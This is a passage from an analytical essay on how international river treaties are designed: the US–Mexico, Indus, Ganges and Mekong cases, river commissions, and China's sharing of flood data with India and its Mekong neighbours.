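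The other source of flexibility is the "minute", a written decision of the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), the joint commission that runs the treaty. A minute sets out how the two countries will carry out or interpret the treaty, and it binds them once both governments approve it. It does not reopen the treaty, so it avoids a ratification fight in both capitals over the rest of the text. Minutes have let the two countries make arrangements that the treaty's drafters did not have in mind in 1944. The 1973 deal on salt in the Colorado was Minute 242. Minutes 319 and 323, from 2012 and 2017, specified when Mexico would take less Colorado water and let Mexico store some of its share in American reservoirs.

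However, minutes tend to arrive late. The IBWC signed *Minute No. 325* (2020), which was meant to end the Rio Grande cycle without a shortfall, three days before that cycle closed. The IBWC (2024) announced Minute 331, which gives Mexico more ways to deliver water early in a cycle, when the next cycle had less than a year left. According to an IBWC presentation, Minute 331 is the first major minute on deliveries under the treaty since 1969.

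### What went wrong on the Rio Grande in 2025

The five-year cycle gives the country that owes water a lot of leeway. The Baker Institute's *Rio Grande Water Sharing Needs Fixing* points out that Mexico remained technically in compliance, however little water it had delivered so far, as long as it could still meet its obligation by October 2025. American officials could see the shortfall growing but could not claim a violation until the cycle ended.

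Averaging deliveries over several years works like the detection lag in the model. With the invented payoffs of the two equal states, a one-year lag requires a yearly δ of 0.5, and a five-year lag requires about 0.87. Averaging makes a treaty much more tolerant of drought, but also more tolerant of a government that would rather satisfy its own farmers this year. It is hard to tell from outside whether drought or a government's choice is reducing deliveries. The Congressional Research Service names both drought and Mexico's internal water management as influences on the deliveries.

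In this case, Mexico had delivered only 425,405 acre-feet with less than a year of the cycle left, under a quarter of what it owed. In March 2025 the United States refused a Mexican request to send Colorado water to the city of Tijuana, citing the Rio Grande shortfalls. It was the first such refusal in the treaty's history. The amounts involved were tiny, averaging 1,678 acre-feet a year, but the refusal was a form of issue linkage because it tied together two rivers that the countries had until then mostly treated as separate subjects.

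Mexico agreed in April 2025 to send up to 420,000 acre-feet of water by October, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S., Mexico agree to new deal that sends water to South Texas* (2025). Deliveries sped up, and more than half of the cycle's water arrived in its last year. But the IBWC had recorded a total of only 884,861 acre-feet when the cycle closed on 24 October 2025, which left a debt of 865,139 acre-feet, nearly half of the five-year obligation.

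Days after President Trump threatened extra tariffs in December, Mexico agreed to deliver 202,000 acre-feet starting that month (Fortune, 2025). A larger deal followed in early February. Rubio and Rollins (2026) announced it for the American side in *Securing Critical Water Resources for South Texas Agriculture*. Mexico would deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet in every year of the new cycle, repay the whole debt under a detailed plan, and meet American officials monthly.

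The February deal removes much of the flexibility in the 1944 treaty, since Mexico has to meet the average every year. It shortens the lag from five years to one, as Texas farmers wanted. The uncertainty had hurt them, and the state's only sugar mill closed in 2024 for lack of water, with the loss of nearly 500 jobs, according to USDA's *ICYMI* (2026). The deal also moves the drought risk back to Mexico, though the two governments describe that part differently. The American officials quoted by USDA say the yearly minimum applies "regardless of moisture conditions". *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought* (Sánchez Jiménez, 2026) reports that Mexico's foreign ministry speaks of complying according to the water available and the conditions in the basin. The next bad drought will probably expose that difference.

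So far the deal has held. Mexico met the minimum for the year ending 24 October 2026, and the American agriculture secretary confirmed it. But the debt has barely fallen, because the IBWC credited just 3,159 acre-feet towards it. Nearly all of the 202,000 promised under the tariff threat seems to have counted towards that year's minimum. Mexico still owes 861,980 acre-feet by October 2030, which is about 215,000 a year on top of the annual minimum of 350,000. To deliver both, it would need to send more than three times the 177,000 a year it averaged in the previous cycle. That looks very unlikely unless the region has some wet years.

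Both sides still call the treaty binding, and its commission still meets and publishes figures, so the treaty passes the legal and operational tests of survival. But the recent deliveries were produced by pressure from tariffs, which are not in the treaty. Bills before the US Congress would write the link between the two rivers into law. Plaza de Armas' *Piden texanos más agua... EU dará menos* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Texas growers were demanding repayment while the United States planned to reduce its own deliveries to Mexico.

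### How long an agreement should last

A treaty with no end date protects the party that would do worst in a renegotiation. The Indus treaty and the 1944 US–Mexico treaty both stay in force until the parties conclude another treaty to end them. The United States and Mexico can adapt theirs through minutes, but India and Pakistan can change theirs only by ratifying a new treaty, and neither has to agree to talk about one. When populations grow and glaciers melt, the party that wants different terms has no smaller step it can take to get them. India has asked to modify the treaty since 2023, without success. A government in that position can either live with the old terms or walk away, and walking away becomes more tempting the longer the old terms last.

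A fixed term makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that fears a bad deal commits only one generation to it. In 1996, India accepted a 30-year term on the Ganges and a 75-year term in a treaty with Nepal on the Mahakali River (Sands 1997). In the repeated game, however, neither side has future cooperation to lose in a known final year, so each gains by cheating that year, whatever the value of δ. This incentive is weaker, though still present, between real governments, because they expect to keep dealing with each other after the treaty ends.

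Expiry also changes which state needs the other's consent. While a treaty is in force, it is the state that wants new terms, but after expiry it is the state that needs the old ones, which on a river is usually the downstream state. When treaties are very short, this happens regularly. One stopgap on the Ganges, FAO's *Indo-Bangladesh Memorandum of Understanding on the sharing of Ganga waters at Farakka*, set releases for only two dry seasons. Later arrangements also lapsed, and no agreement covered the dry season from 1989 to 1996.

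Review clauses should be the compromise, since they give both sides a scheduled chance to adjust the terms before pressure builds. The Ganges treaty provides for a review every five years, or sooner if either side asks. But any change needs the consent of both governments, and one of them always benefits from leaving the formula alone. The 1996 formula was still in use thirty years later. A review clause has some force only if a failed review has consequences, and on the Ganges the consequence was the 90% rule, which favours India.

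### The Ganges treaty runs out

The treaty expires on 12 December 2026, and as of 8 December the two governments had not started formal negotiations. Bangladesh had written to India four times without a reply, according to Outlook India's *India-Bangladesh Ganga Water Treaty 2026*. Bangladesh wants stronger protection, including the 1977 guarantee, but its officials disagree about whether to renew the treaty or replace it.

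India's foreign ministry said in August that any discussion of the treaty would go through existing channels such as the two countries' Joint Rivers Commission, as reported in ANI's *India Says Ganga Treaty Talks via Bilateral Mechanism* (2026). An Indian parliamentary panel had urged the government to start renewal talks without delay. Bangladesh replies that the commission can discuss a binding treaty but can't decide one, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). Bangladesh also wants India to extradite Sheikh Hasina, who signed the treaty for Bangladesh and fled to India after an uprising in 2024.

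Unnamed officials have been more open about what India wants. *Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) reports that the government plans to let the treaty lapse, keep releasing the same amounts for now as a gesture of goodwill, and negotiate for at least 5,000 cusecs more in the lean season. That would raise India's guarantee from 35,000 cusecs to the 40,000 it says it needs for Kolkata's port. On the schedule's average flow for 11–20 April, Bangladesh would get 22,633 cusecs instead of 27,633, a cut of 18%. The Indian states of West Bengal and Bihar also complain that the treaty hurts them, and a farmer beside the barrage told AFP, the news agency that wrote the Geo News report, that none of the local farmers wanted it renewed.

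If India does what the officials describe, the treaty will fail the legal test of survival, but India's behaviour will stay the same, at least for a while. The Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* (2026) similarly argues that expiry would remove the agreed framework for sharing the water but would not automatically allow India to stop releasing it. From 1 January, when the dry season begins, Bangladesh would be receiving the same water as a favour, with no formula to cite if the releases fell. According to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026), Bangladesh has approved a US$2.8 billion barrage on the Padma, as the Ganges is called there. Because the barrage would be downstream, it could only store water that India lets through.

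The drafters could have prevented much of this with a clause keeping the old formula in force until a new one replaced it. India might well have refused, since such a clause makes a 30-year treaty permanent whenever the downstream state likes the existing terms. A shorter extension, of two or three dry seasons, would have been easier to accept and would at least have kept the deadline from falling less than three weeks before the water runs short.

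## Setting up a commission that meets through crises

India could ignore Bangladesh's letters about the Ganges treaty with few consequences, and once two countries have withdrawn their ambassadors, it may not be clear whom to write to. A standing commission gives each side a named counterpart whose job is to answer. If the treaty also requires regular meetings, neither government has to risk looking weak at home by asking for talks after a crisis. Some commissioners can also inspect what the other side is building, which an ambassador usually can't.

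A schedule also makes it easier to tell when talks have broken down. Two governments that meet only when they choose to can go two years without a meeting and nobody can tell whether anything is wrong, but if their treaty requires a meeting every year, both know there is a problem when they miss one.

### The two engineers on the Indus

The Permanent Indus Commission has two members. Under *The Indus Waters Treaty*, India and Pakistan each keep a permanent post of Commissioner for Indus Waters, which should ordinarily go to a high-ranking engineer who knows hydrology and water use. The treaty provides for no chair or neutral member. Each government pays its own commissioner and sets that commissioner's duties to it.

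The two commissioners have to:

- pass data and official notices between the governments;
- try to settle any question about the treaty before it goes further;
- meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan, and whenever either of them asks;
- make a general inspection tour of the rivers every five years, and a special tour of any site "promptly" when either of them asks;
- send both governments a joint report by 1 June each year.

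Either commissioner can therefore require a meeting or an inspection without the other's agreement. On tour, each may bring two advisers, and the visiting commissioner has the same immunities as a delegate to the United Nations, including protection from arrest. According to *Pakistan Commissioner for Indus Waters*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Water Resources, the commissioners split the general tour into parts and usually complete two parts a year, one in each country.

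A large dam takes years to build, so even a yearly visit should reveal one long before it can hold back water. If an operator shuts the gates of an existing dam for a week, visits are much less useful, because only frequent measurements would reveal the closure.

The commissioners can't forbid anything. If they disagree about an Indian power plant, the question goes to outsiders or to the two governments. Either government can take a question away from the commissioners at any time and raise it directly with the other.

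### Did the commission meet during the wars?

Official figures suggest that the Indus commission has met about twice a year on average since 1960, which is twice the minimum. *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960*, a document from India's Ministry of Water Resources that dates from after December 2013, gives totals of 110 meetings and 117 tours, but no dates. A minister told the Parliament of India that the commission held its 87th meeting in New Delhi in the early 2000s. These figures don't show whether the commission missed a year, so they don't confirm the frequent claim by writers on the Indus that it kept meeting through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

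The best evidence for the war years comes from Pakistan's water ministry, which says the yearly tours had gone on for 57 years "without any problems". The Indian total is consistent with this, since two tours a year from 1960 to 2014 would make 108 and special tours could account for the rest. But it would also fit a few skipped years and more special tours.

The two earlier wars were also short. The main fighting in 1965 ended in September, and the 1971 war lasted about two weeks in December. After each, the commissioners had months before their next report was due, so they could have done everything the treaty required without meeting while the armies fought. The 1999 war, from about May to July, did overlap with the 1 June deadline. The commission very likely met soon after the first two wars, but it is unproven whether it met during any of the three.

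The governments have broken the yearly rule at least once. Vater (2021) notes in *The Indus Waters Treaty* that the 116th meeting, in March 2021, came two and a half years after the previous one. The pandemic can explain only the later part of that gap, so the governments had already broken the rule when relations were bad but short of full war.

The commission did recover. At the 2021 meeting, Pakistan repeated its objections to four Indian projects and asked for flow data, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*116th meeting of the India-Pakistan Permanent Indus Commission*, 2021). The commissioners met again in March and May 2022, when neither country had an ambassador in the other's capital. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2022) explained that the talks survived the freeze because both countries saw them as mandatory under the treaty. This is good evidence that a written duty to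 meet can matter, though such a duty clearly has limits. The meetings have since stopped, and the two countries interpret India's 2025 suspension of the treaty differently (Ranjan, *The Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026).

### How much credit the commission deserves

In *Designing river commissions to implement treaties and manage water disputes*, Zawahri (2008) argues that a commission works when its members can communicate directly, meet regularly, monitor what happens on the river and resolve conflicts. Zawahri compares the Indus commission with the committee that Israel and Jordan set up under their 1994 peace treaty, and finds the committee only somewhat effective.

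If Zawahri is right, direct communication and monitoring help explain why the Indus treaty lasted so long. Suppose a Pakistani newspaper reports a secret Indian canal. Pakistan's commissioner can ask the Indian commissioner for the plans and, if the answer is unconvincing, request a tour of the site. Without a commission, the rumour would go to ministers, who would have to respond in public before anyone had checked it.

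The mechanism is plausible, but a comparison of two commissions can't show how much it contributed. The Indus treaty also gave each country its own rivers and came with a great deal of foreign money. And the Indus commissioners still formally had all four powers when India suspended the treaty.

In *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) studied the Indus commission alongside bodies on the Mekong and the Euphrates–Tigris. They list data exchange, advance notice of projects and conflict resolution as important features, and find that these matter at different stages of a dispute. Regular meetings are not on the list. That seems reasonable, since meetings help only if the participants have information to share or a way to settle disagreements.

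### Talks at a picnic table

Israel and Jordan had a much weaker basis for cooperation. In 1955 Eric Johnston, an American envoy, finished a plan that gave Israel 400 million cubic metres of the Jordan basin's water a year, Jordan 720 million, Syria 132 million and Lebanon 35 million. Technical committees from both sides accepted it, but the Arab League's council did not, largely because signing would have implied recognising Israel. Wolf and Newton, in *Case Study of Transboundary Dispute Resolution*, report that both sides generally kept to the shares anyway. The United States encouraged this by offering to fund new water projects only while they complied.

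Israeli and Jordanian officials met privately where the Yarmouk River joins the Jordan, several times a year and as often as every two weeks in summer. Army officers and a United Nations truce observer also attended, according to WaterWiki's *Water Conflict and Cooperation/Jordan River Basin Part II*. If either side wanted more water, the experts adjusted the flow. One arrangement was to lay sandbags across the riverbed to send more of the Yarmouk into Jordan's main canal. The talks were so discreet that their dates are uncertain. Climate Diplomacy's *Jordan and Israel* places them in the 1960s and 1970s, while Wolf and Newton trace them back to the 1950s.

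The talks did not prevent the use of force. According to *Israel destroys Jordan canals*, an entry in an online chronology, Israel suspected Jordan of taking too much water from the Yarmouk and raided the canal twice. Secret talks through the United States led to an agreement in 1970.

The Johnston shares did not hold in the long run either. Wolf and Newton put Israel's later use of the Yarmouk at 70 to 100 million cubic metres a year, against a share of 25 to 40 million. Syria built 27 dams upstream that could hold about 250 million, against a share of 90 million. It took no part in the picnic table talks, so the officials who met on the riverbank could arrange to move sandbags but could not stop the dams. Jordan was left with roughly 150 million instead of 377 million.

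### The Mekong Committee

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and South Vietnam formed the Mekong Committee in 1957, with support from the United Nations, to plan dams and irrigation on the lower river. Under the committee's *Statute of the Committee for Co-ordination of Investigations of Lower Mekong Basin*, each government appointed one member with full authority to speak on its behalf. All four members had to attend meetings, and decisions had to be unanimous. The committee's rules also provided for three closed sessions a year and special meetings at any member's request.

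Wolf and Newton's separate study of the Mekong, *Case Study Transboundary Dispute Resolution*, reports that the committee kept meeting during the wars in Indochina. The committee's river gauges kept working, and Laos kept selling electricity to Thailand for foreign currency despite hostilities between the two. The governments also revised the statute in 1962 and 1972, as *Amendments to the Statute of the Committee for Coordination of Investigations* (1972) records.

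Noel (1967), in *Cambodia*, described one wartime session from Vientiane, the capital of Laos. Thailand and South Vietnam had no diplomatic relations with Cambodia, which was boycotting the session because it could not get funding for its Prek Thnot dam. The US Congress had blocked the American share. The other three members met anyway, took decisions for Cambodia to ratify later and helped look for the missing money, getting within $2 million of the target. According to Noel, they did this because they needed Cambodia, since it sits in the middle of the river and foreign donors wanted to pay for a united project.

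The Mekong committee faced an easier test than the Indus commission. North Vietnam was not a member, so the war's main enemies never had to meet. Members also had little to quarrel over, because the Mekong has enough water that they did not have to divide it, and nobody built any of the planned dams across the main river. Donors had pledged more than $100 million by the end of 1965, so members had a good deal to gain by attending.

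The Mekong Committee's rules required every member to be present, which became a serious problem when Cambodia stopped attending in 1975. *Mekong Committee*, a directory entry from the Union of International Associations, says that Cambodia's absence interrupted the committee, although its secretariat in Bangkok kept working. In 1978 the other three members formed an interim committee without Cambodia, which rejoined in 1991. The drafters could have avoided a gap of more than two years by specifying what the members could do when one was absent.

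### Engineers or diplomats

Engineers can discuss cubic metres of water without conceding anything about borders or recognition, which made the picnic table talks possible. They are also more likely to notice when a technical excuse is false.

But engineers can get stuck on political questions that more technical work cannot settle. Selig Taubenblatt, an American aid official, mediated between Israel and Jordan from 1975 over a dam on the Yarmouk. He recalled that the talks resolved most of the legal, technical and environmental issues (Huang 2018, *The Politics of Water in the Middle East*). One of the few that remained was how much water the West Bank should get. Israel wanted it to come out of Jordan's share, and Jordan replied that it could not speak for the Palestinians. Wolf and Newton similarly argue that several purely technical initiatives on the Jordan failed because they were separate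 from the wider political talks.

That seems right for making an agreement but less so for running one. The picnic table officials were applying shares that their leaders had tacitly accepted, and the Indus engineers started work after their leaders had signed a treaty. Leaving experts out of the negotiations is also risky. *A Breakthrough at Long Last?*, by Frings and Lutz, reports that in the last rounds of the 1995 water talks with Israel, the Palestinians had a single delegate, who lacked the relevant expertise.

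A commission between hostile states should probably consist mostly of engineers who can quickly reach someone able to make political decisions. A treaty can't make the engineers independent, though. An Indus commissioner represents a government and takes its instructions, even when the discussion is technical.

### Staff, powers and secrecy

The other main choices are who employs the staff, what the body can decide and who can observe it. The table compares the three bodies above with the Israeli–Palestinian Joint Water Committee, which approves water projects in the West Bank.

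| Body | Staff | Main power | If the members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indus commission | Two national offices | Settles questions by agreement | Outsiders or the governments take over |
| Picnic table talks | None | Adjusts the flow | No agreed next step |
| Mekong Committee | Joint secretariat | Plans and recommends | No joint decision |
| Israeli–Palestinian committee | National representatives | Approves projects | The project has no approval |

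A joint secretariat can keep working while its members are not talking to each other, as the one in Bangkok did. But it needs a shared budget, and members can fight over who runs it. In 1992 Thailand cancelled a full meeting of the committee at two days' notice and later got the United Nations to remove the secretariat's head. Two national offices are cheaper and harder for one side to control, but nobody works for the commission as a whole, so either government can halt joint work by telling its own office to stop.

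Closed meetings let officials compromise without looking weak, and none of these bodies did its main work in public. But outsiders may then not learn for years that a commission is failing or treating one side badly. The Indus practice of meeting in private and then issuing public statements is a reasonable middle ground, although each government will use its statement to list complaints.

### When approval becomes a veto

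The 1995 Oslo II agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation created the Joint Water Committee, which has equal numbers of Israelis and Palestinians. The committee met 176 times between 1995 and 2008, or more than 13 times a year, according to Hass (2013), a journalist at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Judged by how often it met, it kept operating far better than the Indus commission.

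The results were very unequal. Hass reports the findings of Jan Selby of the University of Sussex, who studied the minutes of 142 of those meetings. The committee approved 66% of Palestinian requests to drill wells and all of the Israeli ones. It approved 58% of Palestinian requests for wastewater plants and 96% of Israeli ones. Approval took an average of 11 months for Palestinian projects and two months for Israeli ones.

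Each side could formally block the other, but Frings and Lutz explain that Israel fully controlled about 60% of the West Bank and often built there without waiting for the committee. The Palestinians could not, and their projects in that area also needed a permit from the Israeli army's civil administration. Eight wells that the committee approved in 2001 did not get that permit until 2009, and then only a partial one. The committee also had no say over Israeli wells outside the West Bank that drew on the same groundwater.

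A deadlock therefore hurt the Palestinians much more than it hurt Israel, which is what Fearon means by bargaining power. Israel would approve Palestinian projects only if the Palestinians approved water projects for Israeli settlements in the West Bank. By 2010 the committee had approved more than 100 projects that mainly served settlements. The Palestinians then refused to continue, and for the next few years the committee met only occasionally, mostly in emergencies.

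The Palestinian Water Authority told Hass that it had approved settlement projects because it had no real choice. It said that most Palestinian communities got their water from pipes that also fed settlements, and that Israel would not approve separate systems. It had also expected a final peace deal to remove the settlements. Selby largely accepts that the Palestinians were under pressure but thinks they bear some responsibility for going along. The World Bank also found that unequal power, capacity and information in the committee had severely constrained the Palestinians, according to Green Prophet's *World Bank Report Recommends New, Equal Water-Sharing Regime* (2009).

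Israel's account is that the committee did what both sides had agreed it would do. Uri Schor, the Israel Water Authority's spokesman, told Hass that the two sides had signed the arrangement in front of international witnesses. Gvirtzman (2012), in *The Israeli-Palestinian Water Conflict*, makes the case in more detail. Gvirtzman is a hydrologist who sat on the Israeli authority's council, and argues that:

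- the committee worked continuously, even in tense times, and approved about 70 new production wells for the Palestinians;
- the Palestinian water supply in the West Bank had grown by about 50% by 2006, against the 20% that the agreement called for;
- Palestinians had drilled more than 250 unauthorised wells by 2005, and Israel had to pump less to keep the groundwater from turning salty.

Palestinian officials say the amount they extract fell from 118 million cubic metres before the agreement to 87 million in 2011. Both claims may be true, because supply can include water bought from Israel, and Selby found that Palestinians had come to depend more on bought water.

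Gvirtzman's point about unauthorised wells is a good argument for joint control of drilling, since one side's wells can damage shared groundwater. It is a poor argument for requiring approval of any pipe more than two inches wide or 200 metres long, as the committee did, and it doesn't justify linking a village's water to a settlement's. The drafter of an approval procedure should limit it to works that can harm the other side, and check what each side can do while an application is pending.

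The two sides revived the committee in January 2017 with a one-page agreement that fixes part of this. Many pipelines no longer seem to need approval, and only the Palestinian Water Authority can submit applications, so Israel can't demand approval of settlement projects in return for its consent. But the Palestinians also seem to have no say over those projects now, while their own wells still need Israel's agreement. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem says in *Parched* (2023) that Israel alone decides where wells are drilled and how much water the Palestinians get.

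## Exchanging data between states that distrust each other

Commissioners without shared measurements can do little except accuse each other. The drafters of an agreement have to decide what each state must tell the other, how quickly, and how the other can check it.

River states exchange four kinds of information:

| Kind | What it reveals | Whom it helps most | Why a state might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
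| Routine measurements of rivers, reservoirs and canals | How much water there is and who takes it | The downstream state, which can plan its planting and spot violations | The figures can become evidence against it |
| Notice of planned works | A dam's site and design before it exists | The downstream state, which can object while changes are cheap | Objections can delay the project for years |
| Emergency warnings | A flood, spill or dam failure under way | People living downstream | A warning may amount to admitting fault |
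| On-site verification | Whether the other information is true | Whichever side has doubts, and an honest state under suspicion | It lets foreign officials into a border region |

Emergency warnings are usually the least sensitive information for a state to share, because they are out of date within days and reveal very little about how it uses its water. Routine measurements are more sensitive, because years of them add up to a record of how much water each state took. India classifies much of its own flow data from the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra basins. If governments decide what to share on this basis, a hostile one can be expected to stop sharing routine data and notice of new dams first, and emergency warnings last.

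### What India and Pakistan owed each other

Article VI of the Indus Waters Treaty requires both countries to exchange daily figures for:

- the level and flow of the rivers at every observation site;
- water going into storage or coming out of reservoirs;
- withdrawals by government canals;
- water that escapes from canals, and deliveries from the link canals.

Each country sends these figures monthly, no later than three months after the month they cover. The figure for 1 January can arrive as late as 30 April, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to help a farmer. Either side can ask for daily figures if it needs them to operate its dams and canals. It can also request any other data about the rivers, which the other side must supply if it has them.

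The rule on planned works is weaker. A country has to notify the other only if, in its own opinion, the work would materially affect the other side. Otherwise it has to supply details only on request, and Pakistan can't request details of a canal it doesn't know about. An annex is stricter about Indian hydropower plants on the western rivers. India must send the design at least six months before it starts building in the river, and Pakistan then has three months to object. India has some reason to resent this, since each notice gives Pakistan an opportunity to start a dispute.

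Each side agrees to share what it knows about extraordinary releases and flood flows as far in advance as practicable, but the clause doesn't specify gauges, water levels or deadlines. India's Ministry of Water Resources described the flood data it sent Pakistan from 1 July to 10 October each year as "a gesture of goodwill". By describing the data this way, India could stop sending it without admitting a breach.

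All of these figures come from the state that owns the gauge. Pakistan can compare them with its own readings at Marala, where the Chenab enters the country, but those measure only how much water arrived. Afzal, in a paper for an MIT course, proposes automatic gauges that transmit directly to both sides and independent consultants to write the procedures. This would cut the delay from months to minutes. A government could still tamper with a gauge or switch it off, but the other side would at least notice if the data stopped.

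### China's flood data for India

The first China–India data accord, from January 2002, covered the Brahmaputra, known in Tibetan as the Yarlung Tsangpo. According to a government answer in India's Parliament, China began sending data on rainfall, water levels and flows from three stations in Tibet that June, and the reporting season ran from 1 June to 15 October.

The second accord, signed in April 2005, covered the Sutlej. India's Ministry of External Affairs published its text as *Provision of Hydrological Information of the Sutlej / Langqen Zangbo River*. China would build a new station and India would pay to run it. China would also report in real time any abnormal rise or fall in the river. A fall can be as dangerous as a rise, because it may mean that a landslide has blocked the river and a lake is filling behind it. This had happened on a tributary of the Sutlej in 2004, and the lake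 burst two months after the governments signed.

In 2013 India asked for a joint mechanism to make China's plans more transparent at 39 reported project sites on the Brahmaputra and its tributaries, according to The Hindu. China was not willing to discuss its dams, but it renewed the accord on sharing flood data. That October it also agreed to start the data season on 15 May, two weeks earlier than before, according to *Strengthening Cooperation on Trans-border Rivers*, another text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

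*Provision of Hydrological Information of the Yarlung Zangbul Brahmaputra River*, a 2014 plan from India's Ministry of External Affairs, sets out the working details. The Chinese stations took readings at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, and an office in Lhasa e-mailed them to India within 30 minutes. Every 12 May, three days before the season opened, China sent a trial message and India had to reply. If a message failed to arrive, India told China at once and China sent it again. Outside the season, China would send data only if the water was at or near a warning level.

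The accord remained safe for China because it did not require China to report low winter flows, which would show that someone was storing or diverting water.

India paid 850,000 yuan a year, or about $140,000 at the time. The plan itemises China's costs at 854,413 yuan, two-thirds of it for staff. In total, India has paid 158 million rupees for data on the two rivers. That is a few million dollars at most, spread over many years, which is little for warnings about some of the world's most destructive floods. The Quint's *China's Data on Rivers Cost India a Whopping Rs 158 Mn* nonetheless calls the total "colossal", and notes that China charged nothing from 2002 to 2007. The bigger problem with the fee is that it only covered costs. China made no profit from the arrangement and so had nothing to lose by stopping, which means the fee was not a side payment in the sense of the worked example.

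### The missing season of 2017

China sent India no data in the 2017 flood season, according to Deccan Herald. The obvious explanation is the 72-day standoff between Indian and Chinese troops that summer at Doklam, a plateau on the disputed border between China and Bhutan. Floods on the Brahmaputra killed more than 160 people in the Indian state of Assam that year. Nobody has shown that the Chinese data would have saved them, and much of the water in those floods comes from rain that falls inside India.

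China blamed landslides in Tibet for the missing data, according to Northeast Live's *China to resume sharing hydrological data on Brahmaputra with India*. That is hard to believe, because the BBC reported that September that Bangladesh, further down the same river, was still receiving Chinese data. The Doklam standoff doesn't fully explain the gap either, since the data were due from 15 May and the standoff began only in mid-June. China may have been punishing India for something earlier, or a real technical fault may have become a convenient excuse. India couldn't tell which, and the accord gave it no right to inspect the Chinese stations, which its experts could tour only after consultation through diplomatic channels.

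China resumed sharing river data with India soon after relations improved. River experts from the two countries met in Hangzhou in spring 2018 and agreed to restart the sharing, as Gupta reported in *India, China hold dialogue on trans-border rivers*. Deliveries began again on 15 May, the first day of the season, according to Dialogue Earth, and the governments signed a renewed accord in June. Later that year, timely Chinese data on rising water let officials in Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian state just below Tibet, take precautions, according to The Wire.

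### Lapsed accords and a very large dam

The Sutlej accord expired on 6 November 2020 and the Brahmaputra accord on 5 June 2023, according to The Tribune. Both ran for five years at a time, so they lapsed when the two sides did not renew them, without either government having to renounce them.

The surprising part is how little the legal position had to do with whether the data arrived:

| Season and river | Was an accord in force? | Did China send data? | Relations |
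|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Brahmaputra | Yes | No | Border standoff |
| 2018, Brahmaputra | Yes, after renewal | Yes | Improving |
| 2021, Sutlej | No | Yes | Poor, a year after a deadly border clash |
| Since June 2023, Brahmaputra | No | No | Poor at first, then improving |

The Wire reports the 2021 deliveries, and RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that China has provided no flow data since the accord expired in June 2023. The state of relations doesn't fully explain the pattern either. China kept sending Sutlej data in 2021, when relations were bad, and was still withholding data during the thaw of 2026, so it seems to decide afresh each time.

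China has started building the world's largest hydroelectric dam on the Yarlung Tsangpo at Medog, close to the Indian border. It will cost about 1.2 trillion yuan ($178 billion), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Seeks China River Data as Tibet Mega Dam Sparks Concerns* (2026). Several large tunnels would divert the river through a mountain, according to the Lowy Institute. RANE does not expect the project to be fully operational until the early to mid 2030s, so India has some years to negotiate.

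India raised the matter at border talks in New Delhi on 6 August 2026, while floods in Assam were in the news. It asked for an early meeting of the two countries' river experts and for technical details of upstream projects, according to The Week's *Amid warming ties, India pushes China for transborder rivers, hydro projects meet* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *China, India hold meeting on border affairs* (2026), does not mention rivers. By 25 August the two sides had agreed that the experts would meet in September and keep talking about data and the lapsed accords, according to *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but that text does not commit China to resume anything.

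*The Week* calls the expert meetings annual, but the *India-China Bilateral Brief* (2026) from India's Ministry of External Affairs counts sixteen between 2006 and July 2026, the last in New Delhi on 22–23 April 2025. India was therefore asking China, which is upstream, for river data in the same two days that it decided to suspend the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan, which is downstream.

The India Forum argues that renewing the expired accords should come first. That would restore the flood data, but it would do little about the dam. Going by the coordinates in the 2014 plan, all three Brahmaputra stations are upstream of Medog, so they would show how much water reaches the dam, but India needs to know how much leaves it and when. A useful new accord would need a gauge below the dam, figures for the dry season and advance notice of large releases. Manhas (2025) wants a binding agreement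 that also covers early notification and environmental assessments.

### The Mekong and the view from space

China's dealings with the lower Mekong countries began in much the same way. From 2002 it gave the Mekong River Commission flood-season data from two stations in Yunnan, the Chinese province upstream. In October 2020 it agreed to provide data from both stations all year round. This mattered because the lower countries complained mainly about China's dams holding back water in dry periods.

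Six months earlier, a small American firm called Eyes on Earth had published a study that embarrassed China. Its researchers, Alan Basist and Claude Williams, used satellite readings of ground wetness in the upper basin to work out how wetness there had related to the river's height at Chiang Saen, in northern Thailand, before China built its largest dams. From this they estimated how high the river would have been in later years without the dams. They also found that the Chinese part of the basin was wetter than average in 2019, when the lower Mekong was at record lows.

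China rejected the study, and the Mekong River Commission attributed the drought mostly to a short, weak monsoon. The study relied on one gauge and a wetness index, which are weak evidence for how much dams, rather than weather, caused the drought. The timing suggests that the study pushed China to share more data, but China never said so, and the commission had already been asking for year-round data.

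Measuring the reservoirs themselves is a better check. Satellite radar penetrates cloud, so analysts can trace the edge of a reservoir even in the monsoon. They combine this outline with a terrain map to estimate the water level, then use the weekly change in level to estimate how much water was stored or released. The Mekong Dam Monitor, which Eyes on Earth and the Stimson Center in Washington launched in December 2020, publishes such estimates every week.

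The monitor was tested almost at once, when it reported that the river below China's Jinghong dam had begun to drop on 31 December 2020. China told its neighbours on 5 January 2021 that it was cutting the dam's outflow for work on power lines. The monitor spared them several days of guessing about the drop and gave them evidence that the notice was late.

Satellites can't replace cooperation. They miss a gate that opens for an afternoon, and they show little at a plant with a small reservoir. They also reveal little about plans. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, studied images of the Medog area and found lost vegetation but no sign of a dam's foundations, so it could only speculate about the design. The Mekong monitor also had American government funding, which made it easy for China to dismiss. The downstream states would be in a stronger position if they funded the monitor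 themselves.

### A warning system with thresholds

The countries along the Danube have run a joint warning system for accidental pollution since 1997. Among river agreements, it is the closest equivalent to an AI incident alert, because it deals with sudden accidents and doesn't require countries to share routine secrets.

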